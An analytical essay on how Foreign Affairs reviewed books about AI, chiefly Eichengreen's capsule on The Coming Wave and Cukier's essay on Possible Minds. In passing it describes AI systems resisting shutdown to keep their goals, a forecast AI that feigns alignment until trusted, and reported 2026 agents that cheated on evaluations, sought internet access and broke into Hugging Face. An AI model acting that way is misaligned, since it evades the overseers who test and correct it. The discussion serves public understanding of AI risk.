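# How Foreign Affairs has reviewed books on artificial intelligence

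## How the journal reviews books, and which AI books it chose

*Foreign Affairs* is an American journal of international politics and US foreign policy. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a nonpartisan membership organization and think tank, has published it since September 1922 and now puts out six issues a year. CFR's *2026 Annual Report* gives the circulation as 222,000, with 55 percent of newsstand sales outside the United States and a growing number of group subscriptions from universities and government bodies. *Foreign Affairs Circulation Breaks 160,000*, also from CFR, gives 160,907 paid copies an issue for late 2007, though the two counts may not measure exactly the same thing. CFR has always emphasized who reads the journal more than how many people do. In the mid-2000s the research firm Erdos & Morgan regularly surveyed Americans who shape policy and opinion, a group it put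 at 483,000 people. CFR, which had an interest in publicizing the result, announced in *Foreign Affairs Again Ranked Most Influential* that the journal had risen from fifth place for influence in 2002–03 to first in 2004–05, a ranking that is now two decades old.

In the first issue, the founding editor, Archibald Cary Coolidge, wrote that the journal would print "honest opinions seriously held and convincingly expressed." It would take no responsibility for those opinions, but it accepted "the responsibility for giving them a chance to appear there." The editors still printed those lines in the November/December 2024 issue, *World of War* (2024). In a longer version, which *Foreign Affairs* reproduces in its app, Coolidge added that the journal could guide American opinion better through "a broad hospitality to divergent ideas" than by joining one school. So a verdict on a book belongs to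 the reviewer who signed it, and nobody can quote one review as the journal's position on AI. By Coolidge's test, the editors are responsible for the choice of books and reviewers.

CFR's president, Michael Froman, calls the journal "editorially independent" in the *Annual Report 2025* (2025). CFR has ties to the AI industry. Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Google and its parent company Alphabet, sits on its board, and a CFR fellow, Sebastian Mallaby, recently published *The Infinity Machine*, a profile of the head of Google DeepMind. Someone reading a review of a book by a DeepMind founder might want to know these facts, though neither is evidence that anyone pressured a reviewer.

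### Two kinds of review

A review essay is a signed article of several pages in which the writer uses one or more books to make their own argument. A capsule review is a signed paragraph in the "Recent Books" pages at the back, written by the regular reviewer for that subject area. In the November/December 2024 issue, three articles under "Reviews and Responses" ran to seven or eight pages each, while all the capsules together shared 22 pages. Two months earlier, the military capsules, listed in a library abstract as Foreign Affairs' *Military, Scientific, and Technological* (2024), covered five books in three pages.

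A review essay is long enough for the reviewer to argue with a book step by step, so readers can see where they disagree. In the January/February 2024 issue, for example, the economist Gordon Hanson reviewed *No Trade Is Free*, by Donald Trump's former trade negotiator Robert Lighthizer. Hanson agreed that imports had closed American factories but disputed Lighthizer's remedy, pointing out that average US tariffs on Chinese goods rose from 4 to 26 percent in 2018–19 and that the trade deficit has since grown. He also drew on his own research on towns that lost factory jobs, and ended by predicting that American prosperity lies in services.

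The journal sometimes lets authors dispute a review of their book. In the same issue, the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato answered Keren Yarhi-Milo's review of their book *How States Think*, complaining that she never defined rationality. Yarhi-Milo rejected most of their criticism but conceded that she had not fully dealt with their distinction between rational leaders and rational states. Capsule reviews rarely have space to give reasons for their verdicts, so they leave authors much less to answer.

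### Who gets the book

The masthead of the November/December 2024 issue lists nine standing reviewers. G. John Ikenberry reviews political and legal books, Barry Eichengreen economic, social and environmental ones, and Lawrence Freedman military, scientific and technological ones. Jessica Mathews covers the United States, and the other five divide the rest of the world by region.

AI has no section of its own, and books about it could be reviewed in almost any of these. Some cover software already used in weapons, offices or censorship. Others look ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do, or to superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly all such tasks. Writers who worry about those systems usually worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users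 intend. A bad enough failure of alignment could lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Loss of control is different from misuse, in which people cause harm with a system that obeys them.

The desk that handles a book probably has a large influence on which of these subjects the review brings up. An economist will ask about jobs, profits and regulation. A historian of war will ask whether the weapon works and whether the other side has it too, and a political theorist will ask what happens to democracies. None of the reviewers specializes in alignment, so a book about it has to interest someone trained in another field and then compete for limited space.

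Freedman's review section has "scientific" and "technological" in its title, but only one of the fifteen books it covered in three 2024 issues comes near AI. For May/June, Freedman (2024), in *Military, Scientific, and Technological*, reviewed three books on nuclear or radiological weapons and two on spies and codebreaking. The September/October selection included the one book close to AI, *Unit X*, which is about efforts to bring Silicon Valley's innovations into the military. The other four were an ambassador's memoir of Moscow and books on Russia's war on Ukraine, the destruction of four ancient civilizations and Hitler's rise to power. In November/December, Freedman reviewed books on a CIA officer's captivity in China, the origins of the Ukraine war, arms supplies to dictators, psychological warfare and the causes of war in general. Three issues from one year are a small sample, but they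 suggest that the section focuses on war and intelligence and covers technology when it has a military use.

An issue could still cover AI in its essays when a desk's list included no books on the subject. In that same November/December issue, Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official, wrote about AI helping Ukraine's army see the battlefield and make decisions.

### The AI books

The table lists reviews from 2018 to 2026 of books that are about AI or close to it.

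| Book | Reviewer | Form | Issue or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Possible Minds*, John Brockman (editor) | Kenneth Cukier | Review essay | 2019 |
| *Power and Progress*, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson | Diane Coyle | Probably a review essay | August 22, 2023 |
| *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar | Barry Eichengreen | Capsule review | January/February 2024 |
| *Unit X*, Raj M. Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff | Military desk (Lawrence Freedman) | Capsule review | September/October 2024 |

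The table is incomplete. It draws on the full list of capsule reviews for January/February 2024, the military desk's lists for May/June and September/October of that year, the political, economic and military pages for November/December, and separate records of the two longer reviews. It covers no complete issue from before or after 2024. *The Age of AI* (2021), by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, is missing for that reason, and Freedman's reviews of earlier books on AI and war would lengthen the list. A book's absence from the table therefore doesn't show that the editors chose not to review it.

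One of the 36 capsule entries in the January/February 2024 list is about AI. The others cover subjects from the medieval rulers of Rus to the French Riviera. The issue went online in December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT.

*Power and Progress*, a history of who gains from new technology, is by two economists and seems an obvious fit for the economic desk. Its reviewer, Coyle, is also an economist but isn't one of the standing reviewers on the 2024 masthead, which suggests that the piece was a review essay. The notice in MIT's *Foreign Affairs Book Review* mentions only that Coyle previewed some of the book's main stories, including the building of the Suez and Panama Canals, so it doesn't show what Coyle thought of the book. Eichengreen's review of *The Coming Wave* is the better one to examine as an example of the economic desk's capsules on AI.

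### One capsule, sentence by sentence

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the AI company that Google later bought. The book covers AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. Eichengreen's capsule has nine sentences and 197 words.

| Sentence | Content | Words | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI and synthetic biology are about to transform the world | 34 | Summary, credited to Suleyman |
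| 2 | They could do away with dull mental work and with terrible diseases | 21 | Summary, no credit |
| 3 | They also threaten the nation-state and society, perhaps fatally | 20 | Summary, credited to Suleyman |
| 4 | Without regulation, bad actors will use them for cyberattacks, pandemics and misinformation | 21 | Summary, no credit |
| 5 | An authoritarian clampdown would take an impossible amount of surveillance | 15 | Summary, no credit |
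| 6 | Bans will fail, because powerful businesses want to sell the technology | 24 | Summary, no credit |
| 7 | Developers should build controls into what they make | 14 | Summary, credited to Suleyman |
| 8 | Audits, international cooperation and a slower pace would give governments time | 34 | Summary, credited to Suleyman |
| 9 | The argument is compelling, alarming and an important wake-up call | 14 | Judgment |

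Fourteen of the review's 197 words, or about 7 percent, express judgment. "Influential", which Eichengreen uses to describe DeepMind in the first sentence, might count as a fifteenth.

The four unattributed sentences are a bigger problem than the shortage of opinion. In these 81 words, two-fifths of the review, Eichengreen states claims without attributing them to Suleyman. The claim that bans "will likewise not succeed" is a forecast, and people who want bans dispute it. Readers used to capsule reviews will take it as paraphrase, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that a well-known economist had looked into bans and found them hopeless. The review's last sentence makes this misreading more likely, because Eichengreen calls the argument compelling without excluding any part of it or saying what persuaded him.

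Eichengreen probably meant it when he called Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* "compelling", but the praise is weaker than it would be in a review essay, because capsule reviewers are generous. In the same issue, Ikenberry called one book "sobering", another "masterful and beautifully written", a third "fascinating" and a fourth an "engaging polemic". In the economic pages of *World of War*, Eichengreen's closest thing to a complaint was that the analyses in an Aspen Institute volume "are not the final word, but they are an important start." He doesn't praise every book, though, and his capsule just before the one on *The Coming Wave*, on Homi Kharas's book about the global middle class, gives no verdict.

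Little in the review shows that an economist wrote it. Eichengreen mentions labor in the second sentence and business interests in the sixth, and discusses regulation in most of the rest, but he doesn't estimate jobs lost or growth gained, or ask who would pay for the audits. With its mention of cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, the review could have run under Freedman's name almost unchanged. In a form this short, the reviewer's field seems to matter most in deciding whether a book is included at all. After that, the book's own author supplies most of the questions and answers, and this author was an AI entrepreneur describing his own industry.

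## The case for doubting superintelligence: the 2019 review essay on "Possible Minds"

Kenneth Cukier, an editor at *The Economist*, reviewed *Possible Minds* in *Ready for Robots?* (2019) and took a position on whether superintelligence is worth worrying about. The essay came out that June, three and a half years before ChatGPT. The book is a collection of 25 essays on AI, and its editor, the literary agent John Brockman, chose contributors who disagree. Brockman's page for *Possible Minds* (2019) quotes a line or two from each. Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype, warns of "a runaway process that will likely kill everyone," while the psychologist Steven Pinker denies that intelligent agents must become "ruthless megalomaniacs."

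Oddly, Cukier agreed with Pinker, who dismisses the danger, but also supported the remedy that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed largely to deal with it.

### From Wiener to the paper clips

The essay opens with the story of how artificial intelligence got its name. In 1955 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky were seeking money for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They chose the term "artificial intelligence" over "cybernetics," which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had made famous, because, according to Cukier, they thought Wiener would make the summer miserable. By then Wiener had moved on from studying feedback in animals and machines to the social effects of the technology, and he feared that machines might one day turn on their makers. "The hour is very late," he wrote in 1950. Cukier adds that Wiener later backed away from his most apocalyptic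 warnings.

Wiener comes first because Brockman had asked all the contributors to respond to Wiener's 1950 book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, according to an earlier review, *'Possible Minds': Will humans matter in an age of sentient machines?* (2019). Both sides draw on him. The note that introduces Pinker's essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, quotes Wiener's remark that the danger comes "from what man makes of" the machine. Russell named his essay "The Purpose Put into the Machine" after a different passage, quoted in Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, in which Wiener warns that people who use a machine they can't effectively interfere with "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really desire. Cukier quotes neither passage, though the second would have helped him because it states the problem more exactly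 than he does.

Cukier then divides AI into two types. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as recognizing speech or reading medical scans. AGI, in his definition, can think and plan like a person and also possesses "superintelligence." Many writers keep humanlike thinking and superintelligence separate, and combining them makes AGI look more remote. Cukier warns that AGI might evolve beyond human control, while the designers of narrow AI might fail to specify exactly what they intend. But when he explains what could go wrong with AGI, he describes the same failure by designers.

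Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then couldn't eat or drink. In the usual AI version, someone tells a very capable system to make paper clips without saying how many. The system turns Earth into a paper-clip factory and then mines other planets for more ore. Cukier calls this "a ludicrous example, but one that's bandied about seriously."

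His wording contains an error that matters later. He writes that the fear is that the system "might misinterpret its instructions," and his paper-clip machine goes wrong through "not understanding" that people value nearly everything else more than paper clips. But in the myth, nobody misinterprets Midas, who makes the mistake himself by asking for the wrong thing and gets exactly what he asked for.

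### Pinker's dilemma

The essay's longest quotation is from Pinker, who calls the fear "self-refuting" because it depends on two premises he finds absurd. The first is that people would be clever enough to design an all-knowing, all-powerful AI, yet stupid enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The second is that the AI would be brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding."

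The point about misunderstanding is a fair objection to the paper-clip story as Cukier tells it, but not to Russell's argument. A machine that maximizes paper clips may correctly infer that its owner wanted a few boxes for the office and still keep making them, much as a tax lawyer may know what legislators meant by a clause and still use the loophole. Inferring what people meant changes what the machine does only if its builders made following those intentions its goal. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, says the difficulty lies in "specifying objectives completely and correctly." More intelligence doesn't remove that difficulty and may make things worse, since a more intelligent machine pursues a bad objective more effectively.

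Pinker has a better reply available now than he had in 2019. People instruct today's AI in ordinary language, and a chatbot won't interpret a request for paper clips as a request for infinitely many. That answers the literal story, but it doesn't settle what goals a system ends up with. Developers shape its behavior in training by rewarding whatever scores well, which isn't always what they wanted.

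His complaint about testing is harder to answer. Companies do test their products, and Pinker is right that prophets of disaster often leave out norms, laws and institutions. But testing helps most when engineers can correct a failure and try again, and Science Focus points out that with a machine more capable than its designers, "this option probably won't be available." Keeping the machine locked up while they study it may not work either. Scientific American notes that nobody has yet built a firewall secure against ordinary humans.

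Engineers also learn little from a test if the system behaves well only until the test is over. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens by quoting such a scenario, which he finds far-fetched, from "AI 2027," a forecast by the AI Futures Project. In it, a superintelligent AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved" and later exterminates people because they are in its way. Whether or not the scenario is far-fetched, the 2019 dilemma doesn't apply to it, because the humans think they have solved the problem and the AI misunderstands nothing.

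People could also hand over control gradually. A company can connect a system to email, then to its code, then to payments, because each step is profitable. In a more modest example from Science Focus, simple social media algorithms pushed users toward political extremes by maximizing clicks. Researchers dispute how large that effect was, but the firms didn't need to be idiots to use the algorithms.

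Cukier leaves out another of Pinker's arguments, that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker says that evolution gave certain primates a drive to dominate, and that intelligent systems needn't have one. Russell can accept all of that, because his concern doesn't depend on such a drive. In the passage on Brockman's page, he worries about machines that preserve themselves "in order to achieve those objectives." A system can't finish its task after someone has switched it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Cukier omits this too, so his readers don't learn how a badly chosen goal leads to a machine that resists correction.

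### The verdict on spending

After quoting Pinker, Cukier writes that the idea of an out-of-control AGI harming humanity "depends on speculation as much as science" and that "committing substantial resources" to preventing it would be misguided.

Whether spending on a danger makes sense depends on how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and how much the spending would reduce it. Cukier estimates none of these. He would have a strong case against the spending if the chance of disaster were one in a billion, or if research could do nothing about it. But if the chance were one in a hundred, everyone's life were at stake and research might lower the odds, even large sums would be hard to call misguided.

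Many AI researchers put the chance higher than that. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. These are guesses, and knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone a good forecaster. Cukier also couldn't have seen the survey in 2019. Still, it makes it harder to dismiss the danger without estimating its probability.

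Cukier rejects the large spending but still asks for safety work. The Internet's engineers overlooked security when they designed its protocols, and the Internet has been vulnerable ever since. He says AI designers should "bake safety into AI at the outset."

He can hold both views if the two jobs are different. Testing a driverless car in fog doesn't require a theory of superintelligence, so a government could consistently fund the testing but not the theory. Pinker takes a similar position today. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, he still calls most "doomer" scenarios "preposterous," starting with the one about paper clips, but grants in the subtitle that "the dangers of AI are real" (Pinker 2026).

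The Internet is a bad example for this purpose, though. When engineers designed its basic protocols in the 1970s, the network connected a small community of researchers, and mass online crime was speculation. Anyone who asked for substantial resources to prevent it would have met the objection Cukier makes about AGI. If the engineers should have prepared for a threat before it was visible, the same reasoning supports early work on loss of control. Cukier could reply that better security would have taken few resources then and that work on AGI takes many, but he never says how much "substantial" is.

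The state of AI in 2019 also made his verdict easier to defend. He wrote that systems were "still rudimentary" and had "only just begun to recognize faces and decipher speech," though he may have been summarizing the critics' view rather than giving his own. He then cited the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AGI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars." Alexander (2026) notes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that an internal OpenAI model has since solved Navier-Stokes, a famous open problem in the mathematics of fluids.

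In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), who campaign against superintelligence, describe that summer's agents in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* as "coordinating to cheat on tasks" and to get internet access. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This is a long way from human extinction, but it has already happened, and it is much closer to Russell's worry about objectives than to a blunder of misunderstanding.

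### Two remedies from the book

Russell proposes "provably beneficial AI." Engineers would give a system a clear main purpose, such as managing a city's power grid, but would also program it to be uncertain about what people want and to learn more by observing them. Cukier writes that such a system should look for ways to lower power consumption but shouldn't wipe out humans to save on electricity bills.

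He doesn't explain why uncertainty would help. Suppose the grid system calculates that a plan has a 60 percent chance of raising residents' well-being by 10 units and a 40 percent chance of lowering it by 10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units on average. If the system first lets a person veto the plan, and that person knows which outcome would occur, they will block the plan when it would do harm, and the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. A system that is certain the plan is good would calculate no gain from asking first, so it would have no reason to accept a veto.

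The calculation depends on the person judging correctly and on people's behavior revealing what they want, but smokers who are trying to quit still buy cigarettes. The proof in "provably beneficial" holds only if assumptions like these are true.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would license the people who operate AI, as governments license pharmacists, and have insurers press developers to look for weaknesses and disclose them. He also suggests an "inverted" Turing test, in which nobody could put a system into production until a highly trained person could spot its flaws. Cukier finds the idea clarifying but isn't sure how far to take it. He would apply such rules to driverless cars, but worries that applying them to YouTube's recommendations would mean an "algorithm commissar" had to approve every line of code. Yet Science Focus thinks a badly chosen goal has already done harm in the algorithms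 that choose what people see online.

Another limit of licensing, less obvious in 2019, is that it works best when someone is operating the system. Dennett wanted AI to consist of "intelligent tools," but the agents of 2026 can work for long stretches with nobody approving each step.

### One more correct diagnosis in a hundred

Dennett's examiner has to be able to see what is wrong with a system, and Cukier doubts that anyone can. A deep-learning system finds patterns in data through layers of connected nodes, and the mathematics is so complex that retracing an answer is "basically infeasible." The historian George Dyson remarked that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently, which Cukier calls "Dyson's Law." He concludes that "the most obscure systems also offer the best performance."

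To show what is at stake, he imagines a test for a fatal condition. Without AI, the diagnosis is right 90 times in 100. With AI it is right 91 times, but nobody can explain how. Cukier asks whether society is willing to "condemn one out of 100 people to death" for the sake of an explanation. On the other hand, nine people might feel that "an inscrutable golem" had misdiagnosed them. (Without the AI there would be ten misdiagnosed people, though they could at least ask someone why.)

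It is a good question, but Cukier gets from accuracy to deaths by assuming that each extra correct answer saves a life. Accuracy also counts the healthy people whom a test correctly clears. Suppose that 10 of the 100 patients have the disease:

| | Ordinary test | AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients it catches | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Healthy patients it clears | 80 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| Correct answers in total | 90 | 91 |
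| Sick patients it misses | 0 | 5 |

In this example, the more accurate test misses five people whom the ordinary test would have caught. With other numbers, the AI would save far more than one person. We can't tell from the totals of 90 and 91 which case applies.

Cukier also seems to assume that the AI corrects one old mistake and makes no new ones. A net gain of one could also come from the AI correcting ten old mistakes and making nine new ones. The nine misdiagnosed patients would have a serious grievance, because the old method would have diagnosed them correctly.

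The 91 figure must come from an earlier group of patients, and it may not hold in a hospital with different scanners or sicker people. Doctors who can see what a system relies on have a better chance of noticing when it stops working. Explanation can therefore sometimes protect accuracy, though Cukier treats it as something society gets by giving up accuracy.

The trade-off may not exist. In May 2019, a month before the review, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that simple models people can read often perform about as well as opaque ones, at least on well-structured data such as ages and criminal records. One of her examples is a list of three rules that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that some American courts use. Her case is weaker for raw images, where deep learning has its clearest advantage, and medical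 imaging is one of Cukier's examples of narrow AI. So hospitals would have to compare the models for each use rather than rely on Dyson's aphorism. If the opaque system saved more lives, and wasn't only more accurate, Cukier would have a strong case for using it, just as doctors already prescribe some drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands.

### What Brockman's site quoted

Cukier had two main complaints about the book. He found almost nothing in it on how to weigh privacy against accuracy, and he thought it "poorly treated" the conflict between transparency and performance, because many contributors praised transparency without considering its possible drawbacks.

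Neither complaint appears on Edge.org, Brockman's website. Edge's notice of the review and Brockman's page for the book quote the same two passages of praise, one for a "fascinating map of AI's likely future" that also surveys the "difficult choices" ahead, and one for the essays' "respect for the human mind and humility about its limitations." The quotations are accurate, and publishers' blurbs always quote selectively. But right after mentioning the "difficult choices," Cukier names three of them: caution against speed, accuracy against explainability, and privacy against performance. By his account, the book handles the second badly and nearly ignores the third. Someone who saw only the blurb would think the book strong where Cukier found it weak. He is partly to blame, because his praise doesn't fit his criticisms very well.

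### The main books on superintelligence

Superintelligence is one of many subjects in *Possible Minds*, but it is central to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Web searches turned up no *Foreign Affairs* reviews of these three books. Such searches can easily miss a capsule review, and only a check of the journal's archive could show that none exists.

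The contents page of one issue offers a little more evidence about the newest of the three, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out on September 16, 2025. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that Yudkowsky and Soares, the co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that the builders of superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' contents page for November/December 2025 lists four review essays, which, judging by their titles, are about Xi Jinping and his father, the US dollar, Putin's Russia and free speech. The page doesn't list the books in the capsule section. The issue was also nearly finished by late September, which left little time to review the book.

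Readers of *Foreign Affairs* encountered Russell's argument a few months before he published *Human Compatible*, but in Cukier's version, in which the machine misinterprets its instructions.

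## Warnings from insiders: "The Age of AI" and "The Coming Wave"

By the end of 2023, industry insiders had co-written two of the best-known books warning about AI. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for a decade, wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023) with Michael Bhaskar, a technology journalist. Barry Eichengreen reviewed *The Coming Wave* in *Foreign Affairs*, but no review of *The Age of AI* in the journal has turned up.

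### What "The Age of AI" warned about

*The Age of AI*, by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, mainly argues that AI changes how people gain knowledge. Since the Enlightenment, educated people have expected to reach conclusions by reasoning that others can follow and check. A machine-learning system can find a pattern that no person has noticed and give an answer without giving reasons. One example in the book is the antibiotic halicin. MIT researchers trained a model on molecules whose effect on bacteria they knew, and the model picked halicin out of a large library of other molecules, though chemists couldn't say exactly what it had recognized. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2021), who called the book "fascinating," took its main warning to be that AI will challenge the primacy of human reason.

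Halicin is a comforting example, though, because the researchers could test it. They lacked an explanation, but their experiments on bacteria and infected mice showed that it worked. The authors' worry is stronger where nobody can run an experiment, such as when a system advises a president that a rival is about to attack.

They also think AI unsettles deterrence, in which a government holds back from attacking because it expects retaliation. To judge that risk, the government needs to know roughly what weapons the other side has. In the Cold War, American satellites photographed Soviet missile silos and analysts counted them. Satellites can't count AI systems, an army can copy or alter its software overnight, and even its own engineers may not know how that software will behave in battle. A government that overestimates a rival's AI may strike first out of fear, and one that underestimates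 it may start a war it expects to win easily.

*The Age of AI* takes a calm view of the changes AI brings. Diana, in a piece also titled *The Age Of AI*, quotes a passage from the book that calls the shift "neither inherently threatening nor inherently redemptive." Kissinger sounded more worried when he wrote alone in *The Atlantic* in 2018, warning that AI would make "mistakes faster—and of greater magnitude—than humans do." *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, finds none of that sentiment in the book. Yet the publisher, Hachette Book Group, now sells the book with a similar warning, telling buyers on its sales page that "we don't know how to control" AI's decisions.

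The reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology also objects to the authors' technological determinism, the view that a technology's effects follow from the technology itself, regardless of institutions and politics. This is a good objection to the argument about war, because whether AI upsets deterrence depends largely on choices, such as whether governments connect it to nuclear launch systems and whether they tell each other what limits they have set. The authors seem to accept some of this, since Glenn (2023), in *Book Review*, lists the need for international agreements among their main themes, and such agreements only make sense if governments could act differently.

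Other reviewers complained that the book was thin. Glenn, writing for the Army War College, thought it an effective primer but said readers who know AI well would find little new in it. The Publishers Weekly reviewer called it "stolid and unimaginative," and Sutherlin (2023) objected to its "nebulous description of a decades-old issue." The authors have a partial defense, since they say in the passage Diana quotes that people lack even the vocabulary for discussing the challenge, but a book for general readers could have supplied some.

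Any of three *Foreign Affairs* review desks might have reviewed *The Age of AI*. In the May/June 2022 issue, *The World After the War*, those desks covered fifteen books, none of them about AI, although the issue included an essay on military AI. A review was more likely to appear in the two issues before that. Kissinger, Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, published a follow-up, *Genesis*, in November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death. The November/December issue was already out by then, so any review would have come in 2025. Without a *Foreign Affairs* review of either book, there is no verdict to compare with Nye's or Sutherlin's.

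### "The Coming Wave" and containment

In "The Coming Wave", Suleyman argues that useful inventions get cheaper and spread, and that their inventors lose control of what people do with them. The earlier waves he looks back to include the printing press, industrialization and the automobile, according to a summary by MFDF (2026), a forum for mutual fund directors. He expects AI and synthetic biology to be even harder to control because they let small groups do great harm, improve quickly, have many uses, and can increasingly act without a person directing them.

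His solution is containment, the power to monitor, limit and, if necessary, shut down a technology. He doubts that it is possible, because governments want to keep up with their rivals, companies want profits and scientists want to publish. But he sees disaster in every alternative. If everyone gets the technology, someone will eventually cause a catastrophe with it. If governments prevent that by watching everybody, they create a dystopia. If societies give the technology up, they stagnate, with aging populations, a warming climate and too few tools to cope. He therefore concludes that containment must be possible.

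In his capsule review, Eichengreen reports several of Suleyman's remedies but never uses the word "containment." He keeps two of the bad outcomes, catastrophe and surveillance, but changes the third. Suleyman thinks giving up the technology would be a disaster even if it worked, while Eichengreen writes only that bans won't work. Readers could easily conclude that a ban would be best if somebody could enforce it, which is nearly the opposite of what Suleyman believes.

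The phrase "must be possible" is also a weak point in the book. Kurkowski, who admired the book, wrote in BookBrowse that this "recurring mantra" leaves readers "less than sanguine." Needing something to be possible is not evidence that it is. Suleyman could reply that he is urging people to try, and that expecting failure would guarantee it. That is sensible, but it doesn't help a government decide whether audits are worth the effort.

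### Would business defeat the remedies too?

The businesses that Eichengreen expects to defeat a ban would also have reasons to resist Suleyman's proposals. A company that would lose a year of sales if development slowed has a motive to fight the slowdown. That motive is weaker than with a ban, because the company would keep the rest of its market, and some firms might welcome audits that reassure customers. The argument may therefore still favor audits over bans, but showing this would require an estimate of how much resistance each would meet, which Eichengreen doesn't provide.

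Bans also have a more mixed record than his "will likewise not succeed" suggests. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though large companies sold them. It helped that those companies had substitutes to sell, and AI companies have no obvious substitute for AI. Efforts to limit nuclear weapons have also partly succeeded. Reviewing Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* in the May/June 2022 issue, Lawrence Freedman mentioned Japan and South Korea, which have kept a nuclear option but for now don't want to damage relations with Washington by getting the bomb.

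In *AI's Wave*, Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) compare Suleyman to the nuclear scientists of 1945 who feared the weapons they had created. The comparison fits his state of mind better than it fits the technology. Inspectors can look for the uranium or plutonium a bomb needs and for the large plants that produce it. But once a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough computing power can copy and run it. This supports Suleyman's argument that AI will spread, but the few companies that hold the most capable models could decline to release the weights.

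Eichengreen could have raised the question about international cooperation on AI that he raised about Glenn Hubbard's *The Wall and the Bridge* in the same 2022 issue. Hubbard's book called for stronger retraining and compensation programs to help people who lose out from economic change. Eichengreen complained that it never explained why, "if the case for them is so strong," the United States had chronically underfunded them.

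Two more of his capsules in that issue bear on audits. In one, on Wisconsin's attempt to attract a Foxconn factory, he pointed out that manufacturers know more about their real plans than the governments bargaining with them. In the other, on financial crises, he described regulators who trusted too much in numerical measures of risk that are "better at predicting the last crisis than the next one." Auditors of AI face both problems. A developer knows more than any outsider about how it trained a system, and auditors find it easiest to test for known failures. He recommends audits in his capsule on *The Coming Wave* without mentioning either problem, though he could have done so in a sentence.

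### Objections the capsule passed over

Captain Brad Worley, who reviewed *The Coming Wave* for the US Air Force's Air University, praised the research but found the book "overly alarmist." Eichengreen also found it alarming, but he meant this as praise. Worley's complaint looks weaker about cyberattacks since AI agents broke into Hugging Face, although no criminal was directing them. Suleyman's warning about engineered pandemics needs separate evidence.

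That evidence is a problem, because Worley also noticed that the book lacks detailed discussion of synthetic biology. Suleyman's background is in AI, and Worley found the brief returns to biology distracting. Eichengreen gives the two technologies equal weight but writes about them as if they were one. The difference matters for containment because a company that makes DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and refuse to fill it, while nobody can do the equivalent for an AI model that people have already downloaded. A government could therefore succeed in containing one technology and fail with the other, and readers would not expect that from Eichengreen's praise or his summary.

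The publisher seems to have noticed where the interest lay. The original subtitle was *Technology, Power, and the Twenty-First Century's Greatest Dilemma*. The 2025 edition that MFDF recommends to fund directors has *AI, Power and Our Future* instead. (Its place on their reading list also counts against Worley's prediction that few people outside technology circles would want the book.)

Mitcham and Fuchs called *The Coming Wave* informative and bold but "ultimately unsatisfying," and described its history of technological waves as "boilerplate." Eichengreen omits that history, so his readers get Suleyman's forecast without the main evidence for it. They also can't see how much of the argument depends on the wave metaphor. Companies decide when to train a model and whether to release it, but no one controls a wave. Suleyman knows this well and asks developers to make better decisions. Still,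 a reader who pictures a wave may think first about how to survive it, and only later about who is making it.

Eichengreen raises none of these objections in his capsule review. He shares the outside reviewers' praise and, like Kurkowski, uses the phrase "wake-up call." The journal's capsule reviewers do sometimes criticize books. In the November/December issue of Foreign Affairs (2023), Freedman praised the range of Peter Englund's book about November 1942 but said that the narrative "lacks coherence."

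### Authors with something to sell

Eichengreen introduces Suleyman as a co-founder of DeepMind. Suleyman had since left and co-founded a second AI company, Inflection AI, which he was running when Eichengreen's review came out. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Coming Wave* mentions Inflection. When Eichengreen wrote that business interests would defeat a ban, he didn't tell readers that he was summarizing a man who led one of those businesses.

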